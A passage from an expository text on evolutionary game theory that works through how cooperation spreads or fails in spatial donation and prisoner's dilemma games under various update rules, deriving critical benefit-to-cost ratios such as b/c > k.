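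For the donation game with eight neighbours, write B for the benefit to avoid confusion with the temptation, and set the cost to 1. Without self-play, a player with m cooperating neighbours earns mB − 8 by cooperating and mB by defecting.

A lone defector earns 8B, and no cooperator can earn more than 8B − 8, so the defector always converts its eight neighbours. The defectors at the corners of the resulting block each earn 5B. The block grows if 5B > 8B − 8, which means B < 8/3. If B is between 8/3 and 4, the block stays as it is. If B is above 4, the block shrinks back to one defector, which spreads again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

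The critical ratio for containing a lone defector is therefore 8/3 with eight neighbours, and the same calculation gives 4 with four neighbours. Death–birth updating requires a ratio above 8 with eight neighbours. Copy-the-best can contain defectors, but it never removes the last one.

Cooperators advance along a straight boundary if 5B − 8 > 3B, that is, if B is above 4. Defectors gain at corners only if B is below 8/3. No value of B allows both, so this donation game cannot produce the combination that causes the changing patterns in Nowak and May's game.

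### Updating one at a time

Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that in most populations, individuals don't all act at once. They repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations, with a single defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 lattice, but let at most one player update at a time. Each player still copied the highest scorer around it. Within about a hundred generations everyone defected, and the same happened whenever they started with at least one defector.

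A long straight boundary shows one reason. At b = 1.85, the defectors along it earn 5.55 and the cooperators opposite earn 6. If everyone updates together, the whole row of defectors switches. If only one switches, it earns 4 as a cooperator, and the defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbours and earn 7.4. The best-scoring cooperators next to them earn 7, so those defectors keep defecting and the new cooperator switches back when its turn comes. Defectors still gain ground at corners, where they earn 9.25 and cooperators earn at most 9.

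If b is instead below 7/4, then 4b is less than 7, so the defectors beside the new cooperator copy it, and the row fills with cooperators one player at a time.

Huberman and Glance's result thus depends on b. Nowak shows a 3×3 cluster of cooperators expanding among defectors at b = 1.59 without self-play, even though only one player updates at a time. Defector blocks start to grow in this version at b = 8/5, just above that value.

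### Errors and other small changes

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Robustness and fragility*, tested four changes to the simulation at b = 1.85, one at a time, on an 81 × 81 lattice:

- They made players choose a strategy at random with a small probability. At 4%, the share of cooperators fell from about 32% to about 15%. At 5% it fell to about 3%, and random choices alone account for 2.5%.
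- They removed self-play. Cooperation no longer emerged, though a few clusters survived if nearly everyone cooperated at the start.
- They let players update one after another, and cooperation disappeared. They also cite earlier work in which it was enough for about 15% of the players to be out of step.
- They paid two defectors 0.1 each when they met, which makes the game a true prisoner's dilemma. Again, only a few clusters could survive, and a little noise removed them.

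The payoffs along a straight boundary explain two of these results. Without self-play, cooperators on the boundary earn 5 instead of 6, which is less than the defectors' 5.55. With the extra 0.1, a defector on the boundary receives it from encounters with five neighbours and with itself, which raises its total to 6.15, more than the cooperators' 6. In both cases cooperators stop advancing.

Cooperation at low temptation (b = 1.3) is much more robust than the changing patterns near b = 1.85. When Izquierdo and colleagues made all four changes at once, with 5% random choices and 25% cooperators at the start, more than half the players cooperated in the long run. Full cooperation cannot last, though, when some choices are random.

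A lattice helps cooperators far less under proportional copying than when players copy their best-scoring neighbour. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, simulated many games, networks and update rules, and concluded that the effect of spatial structure is not robust to a change of rule, contrary to what many in the field believed.

### Mixing two ways of copying

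Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, found that a mixture of the two rules can produce more cooperation than either rule alone. In their model, a player uses proportional copying with probability ρ and copy-the-best otherwise.

In the prisoner's dilemma tested, a player scores 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.1 for defecting against a cooperator, and −0.7 for cooperating with a defector. The lattice had 10,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start, and each played its eight neighbours but not itself. With either rule alone, everyone ended up defecting, but over a wide range of ρ, almost everyone ended up cooperating.

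The explanation again lies in what happens at a straight boundary. The cooperators there have five cooperating and three defecting neighbours and earn 5 − 2.1 = 2.9. The defectors opposite earn 3 × 1.1 = 3.3. Under copy-the-best the boundary is frozen, because the defectors have no reason to switch and the cooperators have better-scoring cooperators behind them. An occasional player who copies proportionally can unfreeze it in three steps:

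1. A cooperator compares itself with a defector opposite and switches, which at first looks like a loss for cooperation.
2. Some defectors nearby now have only two cooperating neighbours and earn 2.2. One of them compares itself with a cooperator who earns 2.9 and switches, so that a cooperator now sticks out from the boundary.
3. A defector beside the new cooperator has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4.4. Next to it is a cooperator with six cooperating neighbours, who earns 6 − 1.4 = 4.6. If the defector copies the best, it switches, and then the next defector along the row does the same.

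Proportional copying creates the irregularity, and copy-the-best quickly turns it into an advance. The first two steps each require proportional copying, so they occur at a rate proportional to ρ², and the process becomes extremely slow as ρ approaches zero. Roca and colleagues found the effect with simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating, and even when the second rule was to copy a random neighbour, as long as ρ was small.

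This partly answers the objection about errors, since a certain amount of imperfect copying can help cooperators. But the benefit depends on the game. In the game above, defecting gains only 0.1 against a cooperator and 0.7 against a defector, whereas in the donation game the two gains are equal.

For small ρ, Roca and colleagues give the conditions under which irregular boundaries favour cooperators or defectors. In the donation game with eight neighbours, cooperators advance if 6B − 8 > 4B and defectors invade if 6B > 8B − 8, so the dividing line in both cases is a ratio of 4. Cooperators could already advance above 4 under pure copy-the-best, so a little proportional copying does not help them there. Between 8/3 and 4 it harms them, because defectors that copy-the-best would confine to a 3×3 block can now spread.

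## Death–birth updating on regular networks

When players copy their best-scoring neighbour, defectors on a lattice may stop spreading, but the last of them never disappears. Death–birth updating leaves more to chance, because a high payoff only improves a neighbour's odds of serving as the model. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that under this rule, full cooperation in the donation game is stable if

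b/c > k

where k is the number of neighbours each player has. The result is for weak selection on a large regular network. With four neighbours the benefit must be more than four times the cost, and with eight neighbours more than eight times. The ratio grows with k because a cooperator pays the cost once for every neighbour, while the clustering that copying produces gives it only one extra cooperating neighbour, however large k is.

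### Players on a ring

The smallest case needs no approximation. Suppose the players stand in a ring, so that k = 2, and one long stretch of the ring cooperates while the rest defects. A player inside either stretch has two neighbours of its own type and can't change. Only the two players on either side of a boundary matter:

- If the defector at the boundary updates, it copies either the cooperator next to it, who has one cooperating neighbour and earns b − 2c, or the defector on its other side, who earns 0.
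- If the cooperator at the boundary updates, it copies either the cooperator behind it, who earns 2b − 2c, or the defector opposite, who earns b.

The cooperating model's payoff is higher by b − 2c in both events, so the boundary tends to move into the defectors' stretch if b/c > 2.

When each individual has more than two neighbours, a cluster usually breaks into pieces that can take so many shapes that following each boundary is no longer possible. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore used pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbours have the same strategy and ignores larger patterns.

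### Neighbours become alike quickly

Let x be the share of cooperators. Let q(C|C) be the probability that a random neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates, and q(C|D) the probability that a random neighbour of a defector cooperates. Counting the links between cooperators and defectors from either end must give the same number, so

x·[1 − q(C|C)] = (1 − x)·q(C|D)

Two quantities, x and q(C|C), therefore describe the whole population. The approximation is that the types of a player's neighbours are independent of one another, given the player's own type.

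If payoffs have no influence, the chance that an update turns a defector into a cooperator is (1 − x)·q(C|D), and the chance of the opposite change is x·[1 − q(C|C)]. These are equal, so x does not change on average. Payoffs add an average change proportional to the selection strength β, which is tiny.

The correlation between neighbours, however, changes even when payoffs have no influence, because a player who copies a neighbour becomes like that neighbour. When a defector turns into a cooperator, it gains one cooperating neighbour for certain, namely the one it copied, plus (k − 1)·q(C|D) on average among the others. The network gains that many links between cooperators. When a cooperator turns into a defector, the one it copied was a defector, and the network loses (k − 1)·q(C|C) such links. Both changes are equally frequent, so gains and losses balance when

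q(C|C) − q(C|D) = 1/(k − 1)

Together with the count of mixed links, this gives

q(C|C) = [(k − 2)x + 1]/(k − 1)

When each individual has four neighbours and 90% of the population cooperates, on average 93% of a cooperator's neighbours and 60% of a defector's neighbours are cooperators. When 10% of the population cooperates, these averages are 40% and 7%.

In the equations of Ohtsuki and colleagues, the correlations settle into balance much faster than x changes. With four neighbours, a small deviation from balance shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each time every player has updated once on average. At β = 0.01, with b = 5 and c = 1, cooperators need about 1,400 updates per player to grow from 1% to 99% of the population. The correlations therefore stay close enough to balance as x changes that it is safe to calculate as if they were always in balance.

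### One extra cooperating neighbour

Suppose a player is about to update and has both a cooperator and a defector among its neighbours. These two are rivals, since either could serve as the model. Each has k − 1 neighbours besides the updating player. The balance above means that the cooperator has, on average, exactly one more cooperator among them than the defector has, since (k − 1) × 1/(k − 1) = 1. Whatever the updating player itself used to give, it gave to both rivals, so it makes no difference. The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is therefore

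b − kc

and this is positive if b/c > k.

The clustering equals the assortment in a mixed population with r = 1/(k − 1). If players copied from the whole population, the condition b/c > 1/r would give a threshold of k − 1. The threshold on the network is higher by one because a cooperator competing to be copied also pays c to help the updating player, and this help gives the cooperator no advantage over its rival.

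To get from the payoff gap to an equation, suppose m of the updating player's k neighbours cooperate. It becomes or remains a cooperator with probability

m/k + β(b − kc)·(m/k)(1 − m/k)

The first term is the neutral chance. The second is zero if all the neighbours agree and largest if they are evenly split. Averaging over all players gives

dx/dt = β·[(k − 2)/(k − 1)]·(b − kc)·x(1 − x)

where one unit of time is again one update per player. The sign depends only on b − kc, so cooperators gain at every share or lose at every share. Above the threshold, x = 1 is asymptotically stable and x = 0 is unstable. The equation does not apply to the ring, where the factor k − 2 is zero, but the direct calculation gives the same threshold.

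In a large finite population, when selection is so weak that chance dominates, the fixation probability of one cooperator is about 1/N + β(b − kc)/2, and that of one defector is about 1/N − β(b − kc)/2. With 100 players, four neighbours, b = 5, c = 1 and β = 0.001, this gives 1.05% for the cooperator and 0.95% for the defector. Selection favours full cooperation in this example, but only slightly, because a lone defector takes over almost as often as a neutral newcomer would (1%).

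### Birth–death updating and the defector next door

Under birth–death updating, the population changes only if the player chosen to reproduce passes its strategy to a neighbour of the other type. Competition is therefore between a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours.

The correlations settle to the same values as before, and the cooperator again has one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours. But the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour and receives b from it, while the cooperator gets nothing in return. Both end up with the same expected number of cooperating neighbours. The benefit cancels, and the payoff gap is −kc. Ohtsuki and Nowak obtain an equation that differs from the one for death–birth updating only in this gap:

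dx/dt = −β·[(k − 2)/(k − 1)]·kc·x(1 − x)

Full cooperation is unstable for every positive cost, and raising b doesn't help.

Under death–birth updating, the rivals are both neighbours of the updating player, so they are usually two steps apart. A cooperator therefore seldom helps the defector it competes with, and the neighbours it does help are more likely than average to be cooperators. If k = 4, b = 5 and c = 1, the cooperator is ahead of its rival by 1 under death–birth updating but behind by 4 under birth–death updating.

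### The replicator equation with a corrected payoff table

Ohtsuki and Nowak extended the calculation to any game. Under weak selection on a large regular network, the shares of the strategies follow the ordinary replicator equation, except that the payoff table needs a correction. For two strategies, with the usual letters for the four payoffs, the corrected table is

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
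|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R | S + h |
| Defect | T − h | P |

The correction h expresses the advantage that cooperators have in local competition. It depends on the update rule:

- Death–birth: h = [(k + 1)R + S − T − (k + 1)P] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]
- Birth–death: h = [R + S − T − P] / (k − 2)

The payoffs that each type earns from its own kind (R and P) matter because neighbours tend to be alike, and those that the two types earn from each other (S and T) matter because a player can gain by lowering a rival's payoff. Birth–death updating weights these two effects equally. Under death–birth updating, where rivals are seldom neighbours, R and P count k + 1 times as much as S and T. In both cases h approaches zero as k grows, so the equation approaches the one for a well-mixed population.

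In the donation game, R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. With four neighbours, b = 5 and c = 1, the death–birth correction is 1.4. In the corrected game, a cooperator earns 4 against a cooperator and 0.4 against a defector, while a defector earns 3.6 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector. Cooperating is better by 0.4 against either opponent, so the corrected game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. With b = 3 and the other values unchanged, the correction is 0.6 and defecting is better by 0.4 against either opponent.

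For general k, cooperators' advantage in the corrected game is k(b − kc)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] under death–birth updating and −kc/(k − 2) under birth–death updating. As before, cooperators therefore have the advantage when b/c > k under death–birth updating and never have it under birth–death updating. Imitation updating requires a third correction, which gives the condition b/c > k + 2.

Other prisoner's dilemmas can behave differently, because the gain from defecting depends on the opponent's strategy while the correction does not. Ohtsuki and Nowak give an example with R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1, where each individual has three neighbours. The death–birth correction is 2. It raises a cooperator's payoff against a defector from 0 to 2, which is more than the 1 a defector gets against another defector. It also lowers a defector's payoff against a cooperator from 8 to 6, but this is still more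 than the 5 a cooperator gets against another cooperator. Neither uniform state is stable, and the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors.

### Can a few defectors spread?

The corrected table also answers the question of evolutionary stability. A few defectors cannot invade if R > T − h, which for death–birth updating becomes

(k² − 1)R + S > (k² − k − 1)T + (k + 1)P

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2008) reach the same inequality by counting payoffs at the end of a chain of defectors. Once the scattered defectors have formed clusters, if one neighbour of a defector is set aside, on average one of the other k − 1 is a defector. The average cluster is therefore like a chain of defectors surrounded by cooperators, and the payoffs at the end of the chain determine whether it tends to grow or shrink there.

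The table shows what can happen at the end of such a chain in the donation game with four neighbours and c = 1. The chain can grow when a cooperator next to its last defector updates, and shrink when the last defector updates.

| Who updates | Rivals | Payoffs at b = 3 | Payoffs at b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperator beside the last defector | The last defector (3b) against cooperators (4b − 4) | 9 against 8 | 15 against 16 |
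| The last defector | The next defector in the chain (2b) against cooperators (3b − 4) | 6 against 5 | 10 against 11 |

At b = 3 the defectors have higher payoffs in both events and the chain tends to grow, while at b = 5 the cooperators do and it tends to shrink. The payoffs are equal at b = 4, in agreement with the rule.

In the stag hunt used earlier (R = 4, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 2), full cooperation is stable even in a well-mixed population. With four neighbours, the left side of the inequality is 15 × 4 + 1 = 61 and the right side is 11 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 43, so full cooperation is stable on the network too. With the other payoffs unchanged, it would stop being stable only if S, the payoff for hunting a stag alone, were below −17. S has no effect on the stability of full cooperation in a well-mixed population, but it matters on the network because defectors there compete with the cooperators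 whose payoffs they have lowered.

The network changes the tipping point much more. The corrected tables give the following shares of cooperators, above which a population with four neighbours each moves to full cooperation:

| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Well-mixed | Death–birth | Birth–death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 67% | 30% | 83% |

At a payoff of 3.5, death–birth updating reverses the risk dominance of defection, but birth–death updating strengthens it. Ohtsuki and Nowak found the same pattern in a similar coordination game.

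Full cooperation can be stable under birth–death updating in some games, such as the snowdrift game. In this game, two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Clearing it costs c in total and gets both drivers home, which is worth b to each. If both shovel, they split the cost. In a well-mixed population some players always shirk, because a player does better by shirking when the other shovels. On a network with four neighbours, Ohtsuki and Nowak's conditions make full cooperation stable if b/c is above 1.7 under death–birth updating, and above 2.5 under birth–death updating. A shirker's neighbour still gets b − c, so the shirker gains less at its neighbour's expense than a defector in the donation game does.

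### Small populations

The rule b/c > k assumes a population much larger than k. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested it on networks of 100 and 500 players at a selection strength of 0.01. They ran each setting a million times, starting each run with one randomly placed cooperator. The cooperator's fixation probability rose above 1/N only when b/c was somewhat higher than k, and the discrepancy was smaller with 500 players. They concluded that b/c > k is necessary but not sufficient for cooperation to succeed in a finite population.

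Hauert, in a 2007 chapter titled *Evolutionary Dynamics*, credits Peter Taylor and colleagues with an analysis that supplies the missing correction. Taylor, Troy Day and Geoff Wild (2007) used inclusive fitness, which adds up the effects of an act on everyone, weighted by their relatedness to the actor. For a regular network of N players, the critical ratio is

(b/c)* = k(N − 2)/(N − 2k)

With k = 6 and N = 100, this is 6 × 98/88, or about 6.7. The table shows how quickly the requirement rises as N decreases with k fixed at 6.

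| Players | Critical ratio |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 13.5 |
| 13 | 66 |
| 12 or fewer | No positive ratio is enough |

The formula also accounts for the gap in the simulations. With ten neighbours, it gives 12.25 for 100 players and 10.4 for 500.

The condition can be written as b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2). The benefit helps cooperators only if N/k is above 2, meaning that a player's neighbours make up less than half the population. For an example at exactly half, consider a network of twelve players in two groups of six, where every player is linked to all six members of the other group and to nobody in its own. A player that updates can copy only members of the other group. Those six all have the same neighbours, so they receive the same benefits, and the cooperators among them have payoffs 6c lower than the defectors' however large the benefit is.

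When everyone is everyone else's neighbour, k = N − 1 and the formula gives 1 − N, the same negative value as for pairwise comparison in a well-mixed population.

### What mathematicians have proved

Pair approximation is not a proof and, according to Wang and colleagues, assumes an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for everyone, and no triangles, meaning that two neighbours of a player are never neighbours of each other. Many lattices contain triangles, which explains why the approximation fit poorly when Ohtsuki and Nowak simulated other games on the six-neighbour lattice. The fit was fairly good on the square lattice with four neighbours, where the shortest loops have four links, and very good on a lattice with three neighbours, where they have six.

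For the donation game, the assumption about triangles turns out to be unnecessary. Chen (2013), in *Sharp Benefit-to-Cost Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation on Regular Graphs*, proved a formula for every finite connected network in which each player has k neighbours. If n cooperators start in random places, death–birth updating leads to full cooperation with probability

n/N + β·n(N − n)/[2N(N − 1)]·[b(N − 2k) − ck(N − 2)]

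plus terms of order β². The bracket at the end is positive exactly when b/c exceeds the critical ratio for finite populations, as long as N is above 2k. The only features of the network that enter the formula are its size and its degree. A lattice full of triangles and a random network with the same N and k therefore have the same threshold.

The formula with n = N − 1 applies to a lone defector among cooperators. Above the threshold, the defector takes over with probability below 1/N. For the earlier example of 100 players with four neighbours, b = 5, c = 1 and β = 0.001, a single cooperator's chance of taking over is 1.03%, slightly less than the 1.05% from pair approximation.

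Chen starts from the voter model, in which every player copies a random neighbour and payoffs have no effect. Its fixation probability is n/N. Chen treats the game as a small disturbance of this process and adds up the effects that payoffs would have on it over time. Each effect depends on how likely certain players are to have the same strategy, which Chen calculates by tracing their strategies back through the network to a common source. On regular networks, the times needed to reach that source depend only on N and k.

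The proof fixes a network and then lets β go to zero, so how small β must be can depend on the network. It also applies only to games in which the gain from defecting is the same against a cooperator as against a defector, as in the donation game. In other games, the arrangement of three or more players matters, so triangles can make a difference.

Ted Cox, Rick Durrett and Edwin Perkins proved a version for infinite lattices in three or more dimensions. According to Chen, they showed that if b/c > k, selection is weak and there are infinitely many cooperators at the start, any finite region of the lattice will eventually contain only cooperators and stay that way. If b/c < k, the same holds for defectors. On the ordinary three-dimensional lattice, each player has six neighbours, so the threshold is 6.

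*Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients* (Durrett, 2014) uses this work to analyse other games on the same lattices. Over large distances and long times, the local share of each strategy follows an equation that combines diffusion through space with a replicator equation whose payoff table is corrected. This gives Ohtsuki and Nowak's idea a firm basis, at least in three or more dimensions. The correction depends on the network only through the number of neighbours and two probabilities that random walks meet.

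For a game with two strategies, Durrett also confirmed a simple test of which one does better. If all k neighbours count equally, cooperators end up with more than half the population under death–birth updating if

σR + S > T + σP, where σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1)

The same test applies to birth–death updating, with σ = 1. In the donation game, the test reduces to b/c > k under death–birth updating and can never be satisfied under birth–death updating. In the stag hunt with a payoff of 3.5 for mutual cooperation, played on the three-dimensional lattice, σ is 1.4 under death–birth updating. The two sides of the inequality are then 5.9 and 5.8, so death–birth updating narrowly favours cooperation. Under birth–death updating the sides are 4.5 and 5, so defection is favoured.

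### Mixing the two rules

It is hard to say which rule suits a real population. Nowak and colleagues interpret death–birth updating as social learning, in which someone reconsiders their strategy and looks at what their neighbours do. Birth–death updating is more like a successful person winning over an acquaintance. Both presumably happen in most groups, so it would be a problem if the success of cooperation depended on only one of them operating.

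Ohtsuki and Nowak's equations make it easy to work out what a mixture does. Suppose each event is a death–birth event with probability δ and a birth–death event otherwise. Both kinds of event push the correlations between neighbours towards the same balance, and in both the share of cooperators changes at the same rate for a given payoff gap. The average gap is

δ(b − kc) + (1 − δ)(−kc) = δb − kc

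so full cooperation on a large network is stable if

b/c > k/δ

Cooperators bear the full cost in every event, but the benefit favours them only in death–birth events. With four neighbours, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is 4 if all events are death–birth, 8 if half are and 40 if one in ten is. The threshold is finite however rare death–birth events are, but without them no ratio is high enough.

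The same condition means that the share of death–birth events must exceed kc/b to sustain full cooperation. With four neighbours, this threshold is 80% when the benefit is five times the cost and 20% when it is twenty times the cost.

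## Imitation and pairwise comparison: players who weigh their own payoff

Under death–birth updating, a player who reconsiders its strategy ignores its own payoff. Under imitation updating and pairwise comparison, players take their own payoff into account, as most people would. This makes full cooperation harder to sustain, even though cooperators and defectors follow the same rule. On a large network where everyone has k neighbours, the critical ratio rises from k to k + 2 under imitation updating, and under pairwise comparison no ratio is high enough.

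### Competing with the player next door

Under death–birth updating, the players who compete to be copied are usually two steps apart, whereas under pairwise comparison the updating player competes with one of its neighbours. Cooperators do badly in contests between neighbours.

As under birth–death updating, the benefit cancels and the cooperator's payoff is lower by kc. Ohtsuki and Nowak showed that pairwise comparison and birth–death updating lead to the same behaviour on large regular networks under weak selection. With the exponential copying formula, the only difference is that pairwise comparison takes twice as long to eliminate cooperators.

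Imitation updating combines both kinds of contest. The candidates are the updating player and its k neighbours, and payoffs affect the outcome whenever two of these k + 1 candidates have different strategies:

- There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of neighbours. In a pair with one cooperator and one defector, the cooperator is ahead by b − kc on average, as under death–birth updating.
- There are k pairs that consist of the updating player and a neighbour. In a mixed pair of this kind, the cooperator is behind by kc.

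Two neighbours of the same player are k/(k − 1) times as likely to have different strategies as two adjacent players, because they are further apart. The total weight of the pairs of neighbours is therefore k²/2, compared with k for the pairs that include the updating player, a proportion of k to 2. Cooperators gain ground if

k(b − kc) − 2kc > 0

which simplifies to b/c > k + 2. With four neighbours, b = 5 and c = 1, the two terms are 4 and −8, so cooperators lose ground even though they would spread under death–birth updating. At b = 7 the terms are 12 and −8, and cooperators gain.

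Ohtsuki and colleagues derived this rule with pair approximation. They attribute the higher threshold to the edge of a cluster, where defectors earn more than cooperators and so are less likely to change strategy.

In other games, too, imitation updating falls between the other two rules. The correction that Ohtsuki and Nowak add to the payoff table is

h = [(k + 3)R + 3S − 3T − (k + 3)P] / [(k + 3)(k − 2)]

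In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 1, 3 and 2, where each player has four neighbours, the tipping point is 21% cooperators under imitation updating, compared with 10% under death–birth updating and 50% under birth–death updating or pairwise comparison. If mutual cooperation yields 3.5 instead of 4, the tipping points rise to 45%, 30% and 83%, respectively.

### A rule with two dials

In *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) treat the classical rules as special cases of one rule. A player who revises its strategy looks at s of its k neighbours, chosen at random. It gives its own fitness a weight θ and divides the remaining 1 − θ equally among the neighbours it sees. The chance that it copies a particular neighbour, or keeps its own strategy, is proportional to that player's weight times fitness.

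| Rule | Weight on own payoff (θ) | Neighbours seen (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | 0 | k |
| Imitation | 1/(k + 1) | k |
| Pairwise comparison | 1/2 | 1 |
| Copying a random neighbour, whatever it earns | 0 | 1 |

To find the critical ratio, they start from a cooperator and compare its expected payoff with the payoff at the end of a random walk of one step or two steps. Under weak selection it is enough to know how alike players are when payoffs have no effect, and on a regular network this depends only on how likely a short random walk is to end where it began. A walk of one step never does, and a walk of two steps does with probability 1/k. For N players, the cooperator's advantage is then proportional to

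- −b − (N − 1)c over a player one step away
- [b(N − 2k) − ck(N − 2)]/k over a player two steps away

Cooperators lose to their neighbours for any positive b and c. They beat players two steps away if b/c exceeds the critical ratio for death–birth updating.

The dials θ and s determine only how much each contest counts. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' formula is easier to read if all the effects of θ and s go into one quantity,

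g = 2θs(k − 1) / [(1 − θ)(s − 1)]

which measures the weight of the contest between neighbours. The factor 2 is there because a cooperator competes with a neighbour both when it revises its own strategy and when the neighbour revises. The critical ratio is

(b/c)* = [k(N − 2) + g(N − 1)] / (N − 2k − g)

In a large population this is k + g. In a finite population, no positive ratio is enough unless g is less than N − 2k.

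With N = 100 and k = 6, the classical rules give the following:

- Death–birth updating has g = 0, and the critical ratio is 588/88, or about 6.7.
- Imitation updating has g = 2, and the critical ratio is (588 + 198)/86, or about 9.1.
- Under pairwise comparison, s − 1 is zero and g is infinite. Only the contest between neighbours remains, and the critical ratio is −99.

The value of −99 comes from the condition −b − 99c > 0, which holds only if b is negative. A "cooperator" would then be lowering its own payoff to inflict a harm more than 99 times as large. Biologists call this spite. Selection can favour it in a small population because the victim is also a competitor. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* derives the same condition for birth–death updating on any network where every player's links have the same total weight, and notes that it is also the condition for a well-mixed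 population. Under these rules, such a network therefore does not help cooperators in the donation game.

### Why ignoring one's own payoff helps most

Increasing g raises the numerator of the formula and lowers the denominator, so the critical ratio is lowest when g is zero. This requires θ = 0, meaning that players ignore their own payoffs.

The number of neighbours a player sees then no longer affects the critical ratio, as long as it is at least two. Competition is only between neighbours of the same player, and a cooperator's expected advantage over a defector is the same whether the player sees just those two or all its neighbours. Seeing fewer neighbours only slows selection. A player who sees two of its six neighbours responds to payoffs about 60% as strongly as one who sees all six.

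The table gives the critical ratio for 100 players with six neighbours each.

| Neighbours seen | Own payoff ignored | Own payoff counts as much as each neighbour's | Own payoff counts as much as all the others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payoffs have no effect | −99 | −99 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 20.2 | 37.8 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 10.8 | 25.6 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 24.2 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 23.4 |

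Wang, Zhou and colleagues simulated the first two columns at a selection strength of 0.01 and found the same pattern. When players weigh their own payoff, seeing many neighbours helps cooperators, because more of the competition is then between players two steps apart.

The critical ratio can also depend on how much players differ in the number of neighbours they see. Simulations with 100 players and five neighbours each compared three populations in which players saw three neighbours on average. In one, everyone saw exactly three, and in the others the number varied from one to five. When players ignored their own payoffs, the critical ratio was the same in all three populations. When they weighed their own payoffs, it was lowest where everyone saw three. The middle column of the table suggests why. Seeing two neighbours instead of three raises the critical ratio by about 7, while seeing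 four instead of three lowers it by only about 2.

In *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process*, Wang and Szolnoki (2023) studied the case in which players see all their neighbours and only the weight θ on their own payoff varies. For a large population in which each player has k neighbours, the critical ratio is k(1 + θ)/(1 − θ). With four neighbours, it rises from 4 to 12 as θ goes from 0 to 1/2.

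Reluctance to change harms cooperators because players with high payoffs hold on to their strategies more firmly, and next to a cooperator the player with the high payoff is usually a defector. If players instead skipped some of their updates at random, both strategies would be affected alike, and the whole process would slow down without changing the critical ratio.

In a finite population, no positive ratio is enough once θ exceeds 1 − 2k/N. On a 6 × 6 lattice where each player has four neighbours, this threshold is 7/9, and the critical ratio rises from 4.9 at θ = 0 to 20.8 at θ = 0.5 and about 85 at θ = 0.7. With 400 players the threshold is 0.98, so it hardly matters in practice.

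Wang, Zhou and colleagues connect their result with status quo bias, people's tendency to keep doing what they already do, especially when it has worked for them. In the model, this bias is bad for the group. But that conclusion depends on weak selection and on games between pairs. Reluctance to change can help cooperators when selection is strong, and θ has the opposite effect in group games on networks with few triangles.

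### Populations that alternate between rules

People may sometimes compare themselves with one acquaintance and at other times look at everyone around them. *Evolutionary dynamics under periodic switching of update rules on regular networks* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the whole population switches between rules on a fixed, repeating schedule.

For the donation game on a large regular network, the share of cooperators follows dx/dt = αx(1 − x) under each rule. The growth coefficient α is positive if cooperators gain under that rule and negative if they lose. This equation has a convenient property. The odds of meeting a cooperator, x/(1 − x), grow or shrink exponentially at the rate α, whatever the current share. If rule 1 applies for a time t₁, rule 2 for t₂, and so on, the logarithm of the odds changes over one full period by

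α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ + …

When this sum is positive, the odds increase by the same factor in every period, and the population approaches full cooperation from any starting mix of cooperators and defectors. When it is negative, the population approaches full defection. Wang, Yao and colleagues prove this for any number of rules in any order. They also show that full cooperation is asymptotically stable in the positive case, even though the share of cooperators falls during part of every period.

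Their example alternates between imitation and pairwise comparison. The growth coefficients are

- imitation: βk²(k − 2)[b − (k + 2)c] / [(k + 1)²(k − 1)]
- pairwise comparison: −βk(k − 2)c / [2(k − 1)]

They set k = 4, b = 2, c = 0.2 and β = 0.01, so the benefit-to-cost ratio is 10. The period is five time units, and each player updates once per unit on average. The coefficients are then about 0.0034 for imitation and −0.0027 for pairwise comparison. Full cooperation is stable if players use pairwise comparison for less than about 2.8 of the five units.

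Wang, Yao and colleagues solved the equations numerically for cooperators starting at 10%, 50% and 90% of the population. With two time units of pairwise comparison and three of imitation, cooperators took over from all three starts, and when the durations were swapped, defectors did. The order of the rules made no difference. The change is slow because selection is weak. When cooperators are taking over, their ratio to defectors rises by about 0.5% per period, so they need some 940 periods to grow from 50% to 99%.

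With four neighbours, the share of time that players must spend on imitation is

25 / (8b/c − 23)

Players must use imitation for 100% of each period to keep full cooperation stable at b/c = 6, the threshold for imitation alone. The required share falls to 76% at b/c = 7, 44% at 10 and 18% at 20. Pairwise comparison alone has no finite critical ratio, but it reduces the odds at a rate that doesn't depend on b. A large enough benefit can therefore always make up for it, as long as players use imitation for some part of each period.

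The calculation is simple partly because both rules make neighbours alike to the same degree, so the clusters are already the right size for the new rule when the population switches. The results come from the equations for an infinite population, and the paper includes no simulations of players on a network. It also does not determine what happens if the switch depends on how many players currently cooperate.

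### Players who also play with themselves

Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki (2025), in *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion about players who hold on to their strategies. They use death–birth updating but give each player a link to itself. This link has weight ℓ, while a link to a neighbour has weight 1. A player who updates can therefore "copy" itself, with a probability that depends on its own fitness. Zeng and colleagues prove that on a regular network with more than two neighbours per player and more than 2k players, a self-link of any weight lowers the critical ratio. Their formula is

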